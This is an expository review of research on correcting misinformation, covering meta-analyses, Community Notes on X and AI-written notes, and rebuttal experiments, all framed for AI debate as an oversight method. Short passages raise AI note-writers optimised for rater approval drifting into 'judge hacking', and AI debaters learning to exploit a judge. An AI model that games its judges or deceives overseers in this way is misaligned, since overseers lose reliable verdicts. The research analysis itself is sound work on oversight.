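A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into an average. Chan, Jones and colleagues, in *Debunking* (2017), combined 52 samples with 6,878 participants in all. They gave a range for each effect:

- misinformation effect: d = 2.41 to 3.08
- correction effect: d = 1.14 to 1.33
- persistence effect: d = 0.75 to 1.06

These effects are very large for psychology. With a d of 2.41, the average person who has read the false message relies on it more than about 99% of people who have not. The task makes such a result likely, because only people who have read about gas cylinders in a closet have a reason to mention them. The persistence effect means that the average reader of a correction still relies on the falsehood more than roughly 77% to 86% of people who never saw it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Counterarguments Are Critical to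 Debunking Misinformation* traces the 52 samples to only 20 experiments in eight research reports, which mixed invented events such as the warehouse fire with a few real political claims.

Other reviews reported smaller figures. Walter and Murphy (2018), as quoted in a table by Chan and Albarracin, found an average correction effect of r = 0.35, a correlation equivalent to a d of about 0.75. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, measured the influence that remained after correction in 32 studies with 6,527 participants. They found r = −0.05, which is only just distinguishable from zero and equivalent to a d of about 0.1 in magnitude.

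The two reviews, published two years apart, differ by a factor of seven to ten on how much of a falsehood's influence remains after correction. They probably included different experiments and compared different groups within them. A writer could cite one to claim that misinformation is almost impossible to correct, or the other to claim that correction nearly erases it. The safer conclusion, which both reviews support, is that corrections remove a good part of a falsehood's influence but usually leave some of it.

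### The claim that new beliefs are 34 times stronger

In a 2025 book chapter, which Chan and Albarracín quote in their reply to Butler's group, Albarracín and Zhou used the 2017 figures to put the odds of misinformation succeeding at 272 to 1 and those of a correction succeeding at about 8 to 1. They concluded that introducing new beliefs is 34 times more effective than correcting old ones. If that were true of speakers in general, a truthful critic would be at a serious disadvantage when answering a liar.

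The chapter's odds appear to come from a standard conversion, which multiplies d by about 1.81 and raises *e* to the result. A d of 3.08, the top of the range for misinformation, gives odds of about 267, and a d of 1.14, the bottom of the range for correction, gives about 8. With the opposite ends of the ranges, 2.41 and 1.33, the odds are about 79 and 11, and the ratio between them falls from 34 to 7.

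Even 7 is misleading, because the conversion is exponential and exaggerates differences between large effects. The experiments measured effects in standard deviations, and on that scale the false message moved people between 1.8 and 2.7 times as far as the correction. If someone takes "272 to 1" and "8 to 1" literally as odds of success, the success rates are 99.6% and 88.9%, so the false message's rate is only about 12% higher. The same two effects can therefore be described as differing by "34 times", "about twice" or "slightly more", depending on the scale. "About twice" is closest to what the experimenters measured.

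The false message still has an advantage, but the people it persuades had no prior opinion, since nobody has beliefs about the contents of a closet in an invented warehouse. The false message only has to create a belief, while the correction has to remove one. An invented true message would create a belief just as easily. The 2017 review compared the first statement on a subject with the second, and the first happened to be false every time.

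### What an invented story can show

In a real dispute, a liar has to make the lie fit facts that support the true answer. In the warehouse story, there are no facts apart from the messages. If an experimenter decided that the closet did contain paint and gas, and that the later message denying it was the lie, the booklet would stay the same and readers would give the same answers. The persistence effect would then consist of people sticking to the truth despite a false correction.

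These experiments therefore cannot detect a truth advantage, however many researchers run. They can show how hard it is to dislodge an explanation people have accepted, whether it is true or false. In a debate, this difficulty favours whichever speaker first gives the judge a coherent story. A truthful critic would be at a disadvantage if the liar always opened. If both speakers open simultaneously, or chance decides the order, the disadvantage falls equally on both sides and may add errors to the verdicts without favouring dishonesty.

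Nobody in these experiments defends the false message either. In a real contest, the liar could reply that the police inspected the wrong closet, or that someone removed the cylinders after the fire, and the reader would again have a complete explanation of the fire.

Corrections are weaker against false claims that people have met outside the laboratory. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* cites research in which corrections of real misinformation were about 60% less effective than corrections of invented misinformation. We would expect this if people have had years to repeat a belief, collect reasons for it and connect it to their politics. The result suggests that a critic will have more difficulty when the judge already believes the false answer. It is weaker evidence on whether lying is easier than refuting, because a liar who attacked an equally long-held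 true belief would presumably have the same difficulty. To test this, an experimenter would have to give people with firm true beliefs and people with firm false beliefs equally good arguments for the opposite view.

### What makes a correction stronger

Detail is the best-known factor. Chan, Jones and colleagues found that corrections with detailed arguments were associated with larger correction effects but also, to their surprise, with larger persistence effects. A long refutation may remind people of the falsehood and so help it persist. But on a single scale, the correction effect and the persistence effect add up to the misinformation effect, so if both are larger, the original falsehood must have been more persuasive in those experiments. Researchers may have written longer corrections for more persuasive falsehoods. Because the pattern comes from comparing different studies, it cannot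 show what would happen if the same critic added more detail to the same reply.

In *Debunking*, corrections had less effect and the misinformation persisted more strongly when people had come up with reasons to support it before the correction arrived. A debate designer would therefore be unwise to let a judge reflect for ten minutes on one speaker's opening before hearing the other's.

Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well when people have seen the falsehood several times, when it came from a credible source, and when time passes between the falsehood and the correction. Johnson and Seifert found that an immediate correction was no better than a later one, but their later correction came only minutes after the false message, in the same booklet. Delay may matter only when it is longer than that, which would reconcile the two findings. If so, the few minutes between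 speeches in a debate would do little harm. Repetition is harder to avoid, because a liar can restate the false claim in every round.

In the same review, corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview, or came from the source of the misinformation. A debater who wants to win will not volunteer a retraction, so the nearest equivalent is a concession under cross-examination. The finding about sources gives some reason to think that a judge would give more weight to an admission from the liar than to the same statement from the critic.

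Who makes the correction also matters. In an experiment on science claims, *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* found that people believed corrections more when the source seemed expert and honest. These traits would help a professor debating a crank, but not a speaker debating a copy of the same AI model with identical credentials. That is probably a good thing, since a skilled liar can also seem expert and honest.

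The tone and apparent source of a correction seem not to matter much. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025) concluded that corrections worked about equally well whether they were polite or rude, and whether they appeared to come from an algorithm or another user. It, too, recommended explaining in detail why the claim is wrong.

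### The dispute over science misinformation

The near-zero average that Butler and colleagues criticised for mixing correction with persistence comes from Chan and Albarracín's 2023 review, which seemed to show that none of this helps with science. The average was d = 0.19 when the review first appeared and fell to 0.11 after Chan and Albarracín fixed errors in their coding.

The psychologist Joe Simmons had made the same objection a few months earlier in *Meaningless Means #4*, on the blog Data Colada (Simmons, 2025). He compared the calculation to judging a diet. Someone who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five succeeded by five pounds and fell short by five, but nobody would average the two and conclude that the diet did nothing. Using the review's own data, he calculated a correction effect of d = 0.48 and a persistence effect of d = 0.39. The combined average was slightly positive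 largely because the data contained more correction effects than persistence effects. With equal numbers of each, it would have been (0.48 − 0.39) / 2, or about 0.05.

Simmons's 0.48 is higher than the review's 0.39 because he accounted for several effects coming from the same study, while the original model treated them as independent. He did not think the choice of model mattered much, and he advised readers not to cite either number because the experiments were too different for an average to mean anything. His warning about precision is fair, but it doesn't support the conclusion that corrections fail, because the correction effect is clearly positive under both models.

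Apart from their argument about definitions, Chan and Albarracín replied that the two literatures seemed to have opposite publication biases. Experiments that found weak correction or weak persistence were missing from the published record, perhaps because researchers who study correction do not publish failures and those who study persistence want to find it. When Chan and Albarracín combined the two kinds of effect, the results looked much more balanced, which they took as a sign that the combined measure was more valid.

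The biases are a good reason to suspect that both separate estimates are too high, and combining the effects does not remove the bias from either one. Averaging can cancel opposite biases when two estimates measure the same thing, but these measure different things. The correction effect for science claims may well be below 0.39, and the combined average cannot be used to work out by how much.

The two teams also disagreed about how much damage the original abstract had done. Butler's group estimated that 35% of the papers citing the review used it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect. Chan and Albarracín went through the same 52 papers and counted six that did so, or 11.5%.

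Suppose that half of a group of judges would pick a false answer after hearing only the liar, and that their beliefs follow a normal distribution. A correction with a d of 0.39, the figure from the science experiments, would reduce the share who get it wrong to about 35%. A correction with a d of 1.14, the low end for the 2017 review, would reduce it to about 13%. An overseer who relied on the review's figure, which comes from mostly invented stories, would expect far fewer mistakes than the science experiments support.

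### Corrections that make things worse

For some years, many psychologists and journalists believed that correcting a false claim could strengthen people's belief in it. In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler had people read a mock news article suggesting that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion of 2003. Some versions ended with a correction. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely to believe that Iraq had had the weapons than conservatives who did not. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect, and one explanation was that people defend a threatened belief by thinking up new arguments for it.

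If backfire were common, debate would be unreliable on any politically charged question, because a truthful critic would push some judges towards the lie. Later experiments have mostly failed to find it. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found no issue on which the correction backfired. Researchers also proposed that corrections could backfire through familiarity, since a correction usually has to repeat the falsehood and repeated statements tend to feel truer. Experiments have rarely produced this kind of backfire either. Backfire may still happen to some people on some subjects, but other problems matter more when designing a debate.

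The word "backfire" can also mislead in the dispute over science claims. Chan and Albarracín wrote that a negative value of their combined measure would signal backfiring. If a false message raises belief by 40 points and a correction lowers it by 10, the persistence effect is 30 points and the combined measure is (10 − 30) / 2, or −10. By their definition, the correction has backfired, even though it moved people towards the truth.

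### Beliefs that people defend

Conspiracy theories are hard to correct because believers often explain away contrary evidence, for example by claiming that the corrector is part of the plot. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (2023), a review of 25 studies with 7,179 participants, found that most interventions did not change people's beliefs.

Lukasz Stasielowicz of the University of Salzburg has since carried out a much larger meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, which combines 273 effect sizes from 56 samples, with 27,996 participants. Dolan (2026) reports in *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* that direct fact-checking and alternative explanations were among the strategies that worked, and that the reductions in belief were modest. It is encouraging that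 alternative explanations have some effect here, as they do for students reading about a fire, because a believer in a conspiracy has a much larger model to repair.

Stasielowicz also judged conspiracy beliefs to be about as hard to reduce as science misinformation, but he compared his results with an early average from the science review (d = 0.19) that mixed correction with persistence. The effect of correction alone is at least twice as large, which makes conspiracy beliefs look considerably harder to reduce. He cautioned against relying heavily on his own average because the interventions differed so widely in their effects.

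Most of these interventions gave everyone the same prepared material. Someone who doubts a vaccine because a relative fell ill gets little from a text about how regulators test for side effects. A critic, whether a person or a chatbot, who can ask why someone holds a belief could respond to that reason directly. If a debate's rules allow questions, the judge has a similar opportunity to have their reasons addressed. Without questions, the critic has to guess which part of the false answer the judge finds convincing, and a judge who believed it before the debate may have reasons that neither speaker mentions.

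## Fact-checking outside the laboratory

In a laboratory experiment, people read the correction because a researcher shows it to them. In ordinary life, a correction also has to reach people, preferably before they have believed the falsehood or passed it on. Corrections persuade fairly well there too, but many reach people late or not at all.

### Fact-checks in four countries

In *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021), Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Two of these, which addressed the false claims that salt water kills COVID-19 and that the world is cooling, ran in all four countries. According to the Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics' *Is there something WEIRD about fact-checking?*, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see nothing, the false claim alone, or the false claim followed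 by the fact-check. All three groups then judged a related statement, and did so again two weeks later.

The fact-checks lowered belief in the false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. The false claims had raised belief by less than 0.07 points, so the fact-checks changed belief more than eight times as much as the claims did. In the experiments with mostly invented stories, by contrast, the false message moved people about twice as far as the correction.

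The difference probably comes from the claims used. Many participants may already have heard the claim that salt water kills the virus, unlike the invented stories, so reading it again changed little. The fact-check was more likely to be new to them, and it left them believing the claim less than people who had seen neither the claim nor the fact-check. "Correcting is eight times easier than misleading" would therefore be a poor summary of this study, just as "34 times harder" was of the others.

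The study shows that professional fact-checks work on real claims in quite different countries. But the figures cover only false claims, so some of the effect could come from participants becoming more suspicious of claims in general. The fact-checks also came last, with no reply, which rarely happens online. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, also initiated the study, according to the institute's announcement, *New International Study Shows Fact Checks Significantly Reduce Belief in Misinformation*.

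### When the other side replies

Mourali and Drake (2022), in *The Challenge of Debunking Health Misinformation in Dynamic Social Media Conversations*, tested what happens when the source of a falsehood responds to a correction. They analysed responses from 479 Americans who read a Reddit thread in which a user claimed that face masks cause a disease called "mask mouth". One group read only that post. A second group also read a correction from a user called Health_Scientist, a third read the post, the correction and the first user's rebuke, and a fourth read all of these and a second correction.

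The false post alone lowered support for wearing masks by about half a point on a seven-point scale. With one correction, support hardly fell. When the first user disputed the correction, support fell by about three quarters of a point, and a second correction made no reliable difference.

The rebuke made people less sure that the question had an objectively true answer, and their average rating on that point fell from 6.2 to 5.0 out of seven. It did not make the case against masks seem stronger. A debate judge knows that one of the two answers is right, which may give some protection against this kind of doubt. However, the loss of confidence explained only about a fifth of the damage. The liar also had an extra turn and a more persuasive format, since the rebuke came with a graphic image while the corrections were plain text.

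### Notes under posts on X

The best field evidence comes from Community Notes, a feature that X (then Twitter) launched in 2021. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts from spring 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these with posts that had spread similarly until the note appeared but whose own notes were never displayed. Over the next 48 hours, posts with notes gained 46.1% fewer reposts and 13.5% fewer views than the comparison posts. Over the posts' whole lives, the reductions were only 11.6% and 5.5%, which implies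 that about three quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note appeared.

Posts that received a note sooner lost many more reposts, but Slaughter and colleagues caution that other differences between the posts may explain part of this difference.

| Time from post to note | Fall in later reposts | Fall in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
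| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Other studies also find that fact-checking notes reduce reposting but often appear late. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a note reduces later reposts by 62.0% and roughly doubles the odds that the post's author will delete it. But the median note took 18.1 hours to appear, while posts on average got half of their first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (2024) estimates that notes reduce reposts by almost half after they appear, and by 16% to 21% overall.

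*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out an apparent contradiction, since Chuai's group also published an analysis that found no effect on engagement. The two results are compatible if the first concerns what happens after a note appears and the second concerns total engagement, most of which comes before the note.

Writing notes faster can remove only part of the delay, because raters must then evaluate them. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 hours before the raters reached a verdict. *Better with Experience* (2026) reports a median of six to seven hours for each stage.

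Nobody knows what share of misleading posts on X ever gets a Community Note, because that would require finding all the misleading posts. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the feature's first four years, 13.55% of posts with a proposed note ever displayed one, after an average delay of 26 hours. Some of the remaining posts were not misleading, but the figure also leaves out every misleading post for which no volunteer proposed a note.

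Ordinary replies appear much faster than Community Notes. According to *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025), 99.3% of posts with a note had drawn a fact-checking reply within two hours. But so had 79% of a small sample of posts that attracted neither a note nor a request for one. If most of those posts were accurate, a reader can learn very little from a critical reply about whether a post is true.

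Notes also seem to have little effect on what corrected users post later. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compares the people who wrote 29,049 posts that displayed a note with the people who wrote 28,886 similar posts whose notes never appeared. The corrected users did not post detectably less misleading material afterward.

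### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has accepted notes from AI systems, though people still do all the rating. Eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the feature at SpaceXAI, reported in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of notes displayed per day had risen by 86% in about a year. Much of this was new coverage, since no person had proposed a note for 42% of the posts that displayed one.

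Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same set of posts. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about ten percentage points higher, and the advantage was smaller among raters closer to either political extreme. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note was rated higher in 54% of the rest. So the AI wrote slightly better notes on average, though it sometimes took jokes literally and corrected posts that needed no correction.

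Despite the better ratings, X displayed 13% of Li and Bakker's AI notes, against 18% of the human ones. Their system received a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports the opposite across the platform, where X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. This is probably because AI systems write about posts that users have already flagged, while people also write about obscure posts that few raters will see.

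All of these comparisons measure whether raters approved of a note, not whether it was accurate. Miller's team trained one of its models on what people had previously found helpful, and its system deletes notes whose early ratings suggest that they will fail. If what raters prefer differs from what is true, this kind of optimisation could lead to judge hacking. A 2024 study cited by Miller and colleagues is somewhat reassuring. It found that 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but it came out before X admitted AI writers.

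### What is known about Brandolini's law

A test of Brandolini's law would have to measure both the effort of producing a set of false claims and the effort of refuting them to a fixed standard. None of these studies did that, and the law's factor of ten seems to be a figure of speech.

R Street's count of ratings comes closest to measuring the effort of correction. Volunteers supplied 908 ratings for every human-written note that X displayed and 304 for every AI-written one. If a rating takes 30 seconds, each displayed human-written note requires about seven and a half hours of rating, while a false post might take a minute to type. That would be a ratio of about 450 to one, far worse than Brandolini's ten to one.

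But most of this effort goes into getting people with opposing views to agree, and the count includes ratings of notes that failed. Writing a refutation is often quick, as the replies on X suggest. A single note can also reach a very large audience. The posts with notes that Slaughter and colleagues studied averaged 2.7 million views, so even seven hours of volunteers' time is very little per reader.

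The evidence on speed and reach is better, but most of it is not directly about corrections. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* describes a 2018 study of more than 125,000 news stories on Twitter, in which false stories spread faster and farther than true ones. That study did not compare falsehoods with their corrections, and the pattern varies between platforms. On the reach of corrections, Chuai and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which more than half of American adults had never visited a fact-checking website.

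Many people expect AI to give falsehood the advantage. Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies in *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths* and wrote that AI-generated content is likely to increase the volume and speed of misleading material. This is plausible, but their review did not measure it.

AI makes a bigger difference to long false arguments than to short false posts, which already took almost no effort to write. A long argument with citations and a ready answer to every objection used to take skill and time. AI also reduces the work of researching and writing a correction, which was a large part of the fact-checker's job. R Street estimated that AI notes may have saved between $577,000 and $3.4 million in professional labour over seven months.

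AI could narrow the gap in effort between writing misleading claims and writing corrections, while leaving people with far more to judge. As writing gets easier for both sides, judging becomes the largest part of the work. On X, AI-written notes waited a median of 6.0 hours for a verdict and human-written notes 6.3 hours, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Which handicaps remain in a debate

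In a judged debate, the critic replies before the verdict, and everyone who heard the lie also hears the reply. This removes the handicaps that most weaken fact-checking on X. The 46% fall in reposts after a note appears is therefore a better guide to debate than the 12% fall overall, although not reposting a claim is a much weaker response than deciding it is false. Training also penalises the losing debater, whereas a note on X seems to give an author little reason to stop posting false claims.

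Limited attention remains a problem. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of notes without a verdict had fewer than ten ratings, and ten is effectively the minimum for display. A developer can pay judges to finish every case, but can then afford fewer cases. During training, judging a sample of the system's answers may be enough, but a sample offers little protection where a single lie could be disastrous.

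The volume of claims can also be a problem within a single debate. A liar can make 20 false statements in one speech, and a critic who answers them all may exhaust the judge. Rules that make the debaters pursue one disputed claim at a time reduce the liar's advantage if the critic knows which claim to pick.

Prior belief is the hardest of these handicaps to remove. The post with the most proposed notes in Mohammadi's data was Donald Trump's 2023 post of his police photograph, which he captioned as election interference. Volunteers wrote 90 notes on it, but none had enough agreement to be displayed when Mohammadi and colleagues wrote their paper. X can leave such disputes unresolved, whereas a debate judge has to choose an answer. In the first four years, 87.7% of all notes received no verdict. The notes that X displays are therefore probably more accurate than its volunteers' verdicts would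 be if they had to rule on every post.

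## Rebuttals heard alongside the false claim

Most fact-checks reach people after they have already heard the false claim. Textbook writers and radio producers can present a false claim and its rebuttal to the same audience within minutes, which is closer to what happens in a debate. Experiments on this arrangement usually find that a prompt rebuttal reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. In most of these experiments, the rebuttal also comes last.

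### Refutation texts

Teachers use refutation texts to correct misconceptions about science. The writer states the misconception, says that it is wrong, and gives the correct explanation. For example, a writer might begin with the common belief that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun. The writer would then say that this is wrong, since the Earth is closest in early January, and explain that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons. An ordinary textbook passage would explain the tilt without mentioning the misconception.

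*The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 studies with 10,265 participants. Each study compared people who read a refutation text, which names a misconception and rejects it, with people who read a text on the same subject without a refutation. Those who read the refutation had more accurate beliefs afterwards, by g = 0.37 (g is d with a correction for small samples). The average reader of a refutation text did better than about 64% of those who read the other text. Because both groups read about the same subject, the difference reflects the effect of the refutation. This is a reason for a truthful debater to attack the false answer as well as argue for the true one.

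Danielson and colleagues think refutation texts work because the reader has the old idea and the new one in mind at the same time, notices that they conflict, and can compare them. If so, a critic in a debate should restate the liar's claim just before answering it, even though this repeats the falsehood.

The same team tested 26 features of the studies that might explain when refutation works best, such as the readers' level of education, the style of the text and the delay before the test. None made a reliable difference, and refutation worked about as well on controversial subjects as on uncontroversial ones. Some of these comparisons rested on only a handful of studies. Danielson and colleagues concluded that the advantage is modest but consistent. "Consistent" seems too strong, because their estimate of the plausible range for the effect in a new study runs from −0.53 to 1.26. Refutation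 texts probably do worse than ordinary ones in some settings, and the 26 features don't show which.

The benefit was clear for factual beliefs but not for attitudes, which only seven studies measured. A judge deciding a question of fact may therefore gain more from a refutation than one deciding what someone should do.

Like the warehouse experiments, these studies cannot show whether true refutations persuade people better than false ones, because every refutation in them was true. A liar could use the same format and write, "Many people believe the Earth's tilt causes the seasons. This is a myth. The real cause is the Earth's distance from the Sun."

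### Raising the other side's case

A speaker can also raise the opposing case before an opponent does. Persuasion researchers call such a message two-sided. It is refutational if the speaker answers the opposing arguments and nonrefutational if the speaker only mentions them. *Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990) compared both kinds with one-sided messages, using 17 messages. Refutational messages persuaded people most, followed by one-sided messages and then nonrefutational ones. An earlier meta-analysis had produced the same ranking.

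The effect disappears when refutational and nonrefutational two-sided messages are combined. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 107 comparisons of two-sided and one-sided messages, with 20,111 participants, and found an average correlation of −0.002. The average for nonrefutational messages alone was reliably negative but tiny, equivalent to a d of about 0.1 at most.

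This small penalty could fall on honest speakers, who may have to admit that one piece of evidence points against them and that they can't explain it. Messages of that kind persuaded people least. The penalty is probably smaller in a debate, because the opponent will bring up the evidence anyway and a judge may trust a speaker less for leaving it out.

O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed 30 such choices, including whether to use stories or statistics and whether to make strong or mild threats. For a typical choice, the average correlation with persuasion was only about 0.1. For 28 of the 30 choices, the version that usually persuaded better could still be expected to do worse in some new studies. So a liar probably cannot rely on any one trick of presentation. But these experiments mostly tested one choice at a time, while an AI debater could learn through training which combination works on a particular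 judge.

Including more evidence was one of the two dependable ways to make a message more persuasive, and it had a correlation of 0.225 with persuasion. The other was a sales technique that briefly confuses the listener before making the request. Including more evidence should favour the truthful side only when the judge can check that evidence.

### Replying to a science denier

Of these experiments, the six in *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (Schmid and Betsch, 2019) came closest to a debate, with two speakers. The 1,773 online participants, in Germany and the United States, heard or read a radio discussion. In five of the experiments, a guest opposed vaccination against dysomeria, an invented disease, and in the other a guest opposed action on climate change. The vaccine opponent said nobody should be expected to get vaccinated unless the vaccine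 was 100% safe, and also appealed to a conspiracy theory.

The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of the discussion. In the first, nobody replied. In the second, an advocate for science used topic rebuttal, which answers the claim with facts, such as the vaccine's good safety record. In the third, the advocate used technique rebuttal, which exposes the misleading form of the argument, and explained that 100% safety is an impossible expectation because no medical product, not even aspirin, meets it. In the fourth, the advocate used both. Before and after the discussion, participants rated their attitude to vaccination (or climate action) and their intention to act on it.

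The denier did the most damage when nobody replied. The table gives the benefit of each kind of reply as a g, with the six experiments combined. (The attitude figures for topic and technique rebuttal come from five of them.)

| Comparison | Attitude | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Any rebuttal against no reply | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Technique rebuttal against no technique rebuttal | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Topic rebuttal against no topic rebuttal | 0.21 | 0.33 |
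| Both rebuttals against only one | 0.14 | 0.09 |

The separate figures for topic and technique rebuttals understate the effect of a single rebuttal, because about half of the people who heard no technique rebuttal did hear a topic rebuttal, and vice versa. If the two types work equally well and hearing both adds nothing, each figure should be about half the benefit of a single rebuttal, which is roughly what happened. The extra benefit of using both was too small to distinguish from zero, so one rebuttal seems to have provided most of the benefit.

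Even with a reply, the discussion usually left people less favourable to vaccination than before. Schmid and Betsch therefore advised scientists to take part unless their refusal would get the discussion cancelled.

That comparison is harsher than the one an overseer would make. In the first experiment, participants' average intention to get vaccinated was 77 out of 100 before anyone spoke, so the denier had more room to lower it than the advocate had to raise it. A listener who falls from 77 to 65 still favours vaccination. People use debate, however, for questions on which the judge would otherwise be close to guessing.

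Schmid and Betsch looked for backfire among people with reasons to resist the advocate and found none. The denier did more damage to people with low confidence in vaccines, but they also benefited more from a reply. It reduced the damage by about 12 to 15 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 5 to 7 points for people with high confidence. Among Americans, the denier also did more damage to conservatives than to liberals when there was no reply, and a reply helped conservatives more. These subgroup results are encouraging for debates before sceptical judges, though Schmid and Betsch called them only suggestive. Part of the larger benefit may reflect the larger damage.

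It is less clear why the replies worked. In the first two experiments, people rated the denier about as persuasive, or his arguments about as strong, whether or not they had heard a technique rebuttal. A critic may therefore limit a lie's influence without making the lie look weak.

The wording of a reply may also matter. In the third experiment, the advocate who used only technique rebuttal ended by calling the denier's claims untenable. Technique rebuttal worked less well here than in the earlier experiments, and participants thought worse of the advocate's character than in the other rebuttal versions. Schmid and Betsch suspected that the closing line sounded too dismissive and replaced it with a plain recommendation to get vaccinated.

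Technique rebuttal is attractive for debate because a critic can use it without knowing much about the subject, and the same few misleading forms of argument turn up in many fields. It might also help against an obfuscated argument, where the critic cannot find the false step. But a liar can accuse a truthful speaker of using the same techniques. He can call a true claim that a company hid its test results a conspiracy theory, or dismiss a reasonable request for safety data as an impossible expectation. Only the truthful side used technique rebuttal in these experiments, so they do not show whether it works better against false claims than against true ones.

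### When a true rebuttal fails

Later studies have found that a correct reply can fail because of the feelings it provokes. In *Strategies to correct vaccine misinformation on social media for pregnant women* (Jheng, Van de Cruys and colleagues, 2025), 432 women who were pregnant or planning pregnancy read vaccine misinformation followed by either a correction or an unrelated text. The four corrections were stories or plain explanations, with or without an emphasis on harm. All except the story that stressed harm reduced misconceptions more than the unrelated text did. Among women who were not sceptical of vaccines, that story also provoked the most negative emotion, which seems to have weakened the correction.

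Anger may work in a similar way. Ellwood (2021), in *Study suggests persuasive messaging can help counter vaccine misinformation by mitigating anger*, describes an experiment in which refutational two-sided messages improved attitudes to vaccines by making people less angry. A truthful debater therefore has to manage the judge's emotions as well as get the facts right, and a skilled liar can try to make that harder.

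The format of a public discussion can also mislead. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) argued that presenting a denier and a scientist as equals spreads misinformation while appearing objective. They suggested that journalists weight each position by its evidence, for example by inviting more scientists. An overseer can't do this, because nobody knows before the debate which side has the better evidence. The judge would have to ignore the appearance of balance and focus on the arguments.

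### A denier who cannot answer

In Schmid and Betsch's experiments, the denier never replied to the advocate. He could easily have said that he was asking only for the full trial data, not perfection, and that the advocate had avoided the question by talking about aspirin. The advocate would then have needed another answer. Danielson and colleagues likewise left out studies in which readers could discuss the text with a teacher or another student. Participants in these experiments mostly saw a fixed script, unlike jurors listening to opposing witnesses.

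In Mourali and Drake's face mask experiment, a reply from the false side undid the benefit of a correction. Schmid and Betsch did not let the denier reply, so the benefits they measured may be too large for a debate in which the liar can answer, although they did not let the advocate question the denier either.

The existing experiments combine the benefit of a true rebuttal with the benefit of speaking last. A useful extension would separate the two by letting the denier speak again after the advocate in half of the sessions and letting the advocate speak last in the other half.

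### Competing political messages

Political scientists have studied competition between arguments more directly, though usually on policy questions where neither side is lying. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested how competing messages affected opinions about a plan to limit urban growth. One message for the plan stressed preserving open space, and one against it stressed higher housing costs. Both were strong frames, meaning that people in a preliminary test had found them compelling. A weaker message against the plan claimed that voters were not competent to decide such a complicated matter.

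When people read two strong messages on opposite sides, the effects roughly cancelled out. When one message was strong and the other weak, the strong one persuaded people more, and the weak one sometimes pushed them further from the side it supported. The strength of a message mattered more than how often people encountered it, which favors a critic whose opponent keeps repeating a poor argument.

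But Chong and Druckman measured a message's strength by how compelling people found it, not by whether it was true, so a liar with the more compelling story would have the same advantage. And when opposing messages cancel out, the judge only returns to their prior belief, which may favour the false answer.

### Order and delay

In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman separated competing messages by days or weeks. Most people gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who processed the information more deliberately held on to their first opinion and gave more weight to the earlier message.

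Suppose two equally strong messages each move opinion by 20 points, in opposite directions, and half of a message's effect fades within a week. Someone who hears both on the same day ends up where they started, but someone who hears them a week apart ends up 10 points closer to the later speaker's side. A debate held in one sitting mostly avoids this problem. In a written debate that lasts for weeks, the order of the speeches could affect the verdict, and could favour different sides with different judges.

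Delay after the last speech may also be risky because of the sleeper effect, in which people discount a message at first, perhaps because they distrust its source, but find it more persuasive later. In a 2004 meta-analysis, Kumkale and Albarracín found that this happened when both the arguments and the reason for discounting them had made a strong first impression. The increase in persuasion was larger among people who were more able or motivated to think about the message, and when the reason for discounting it came after the message.

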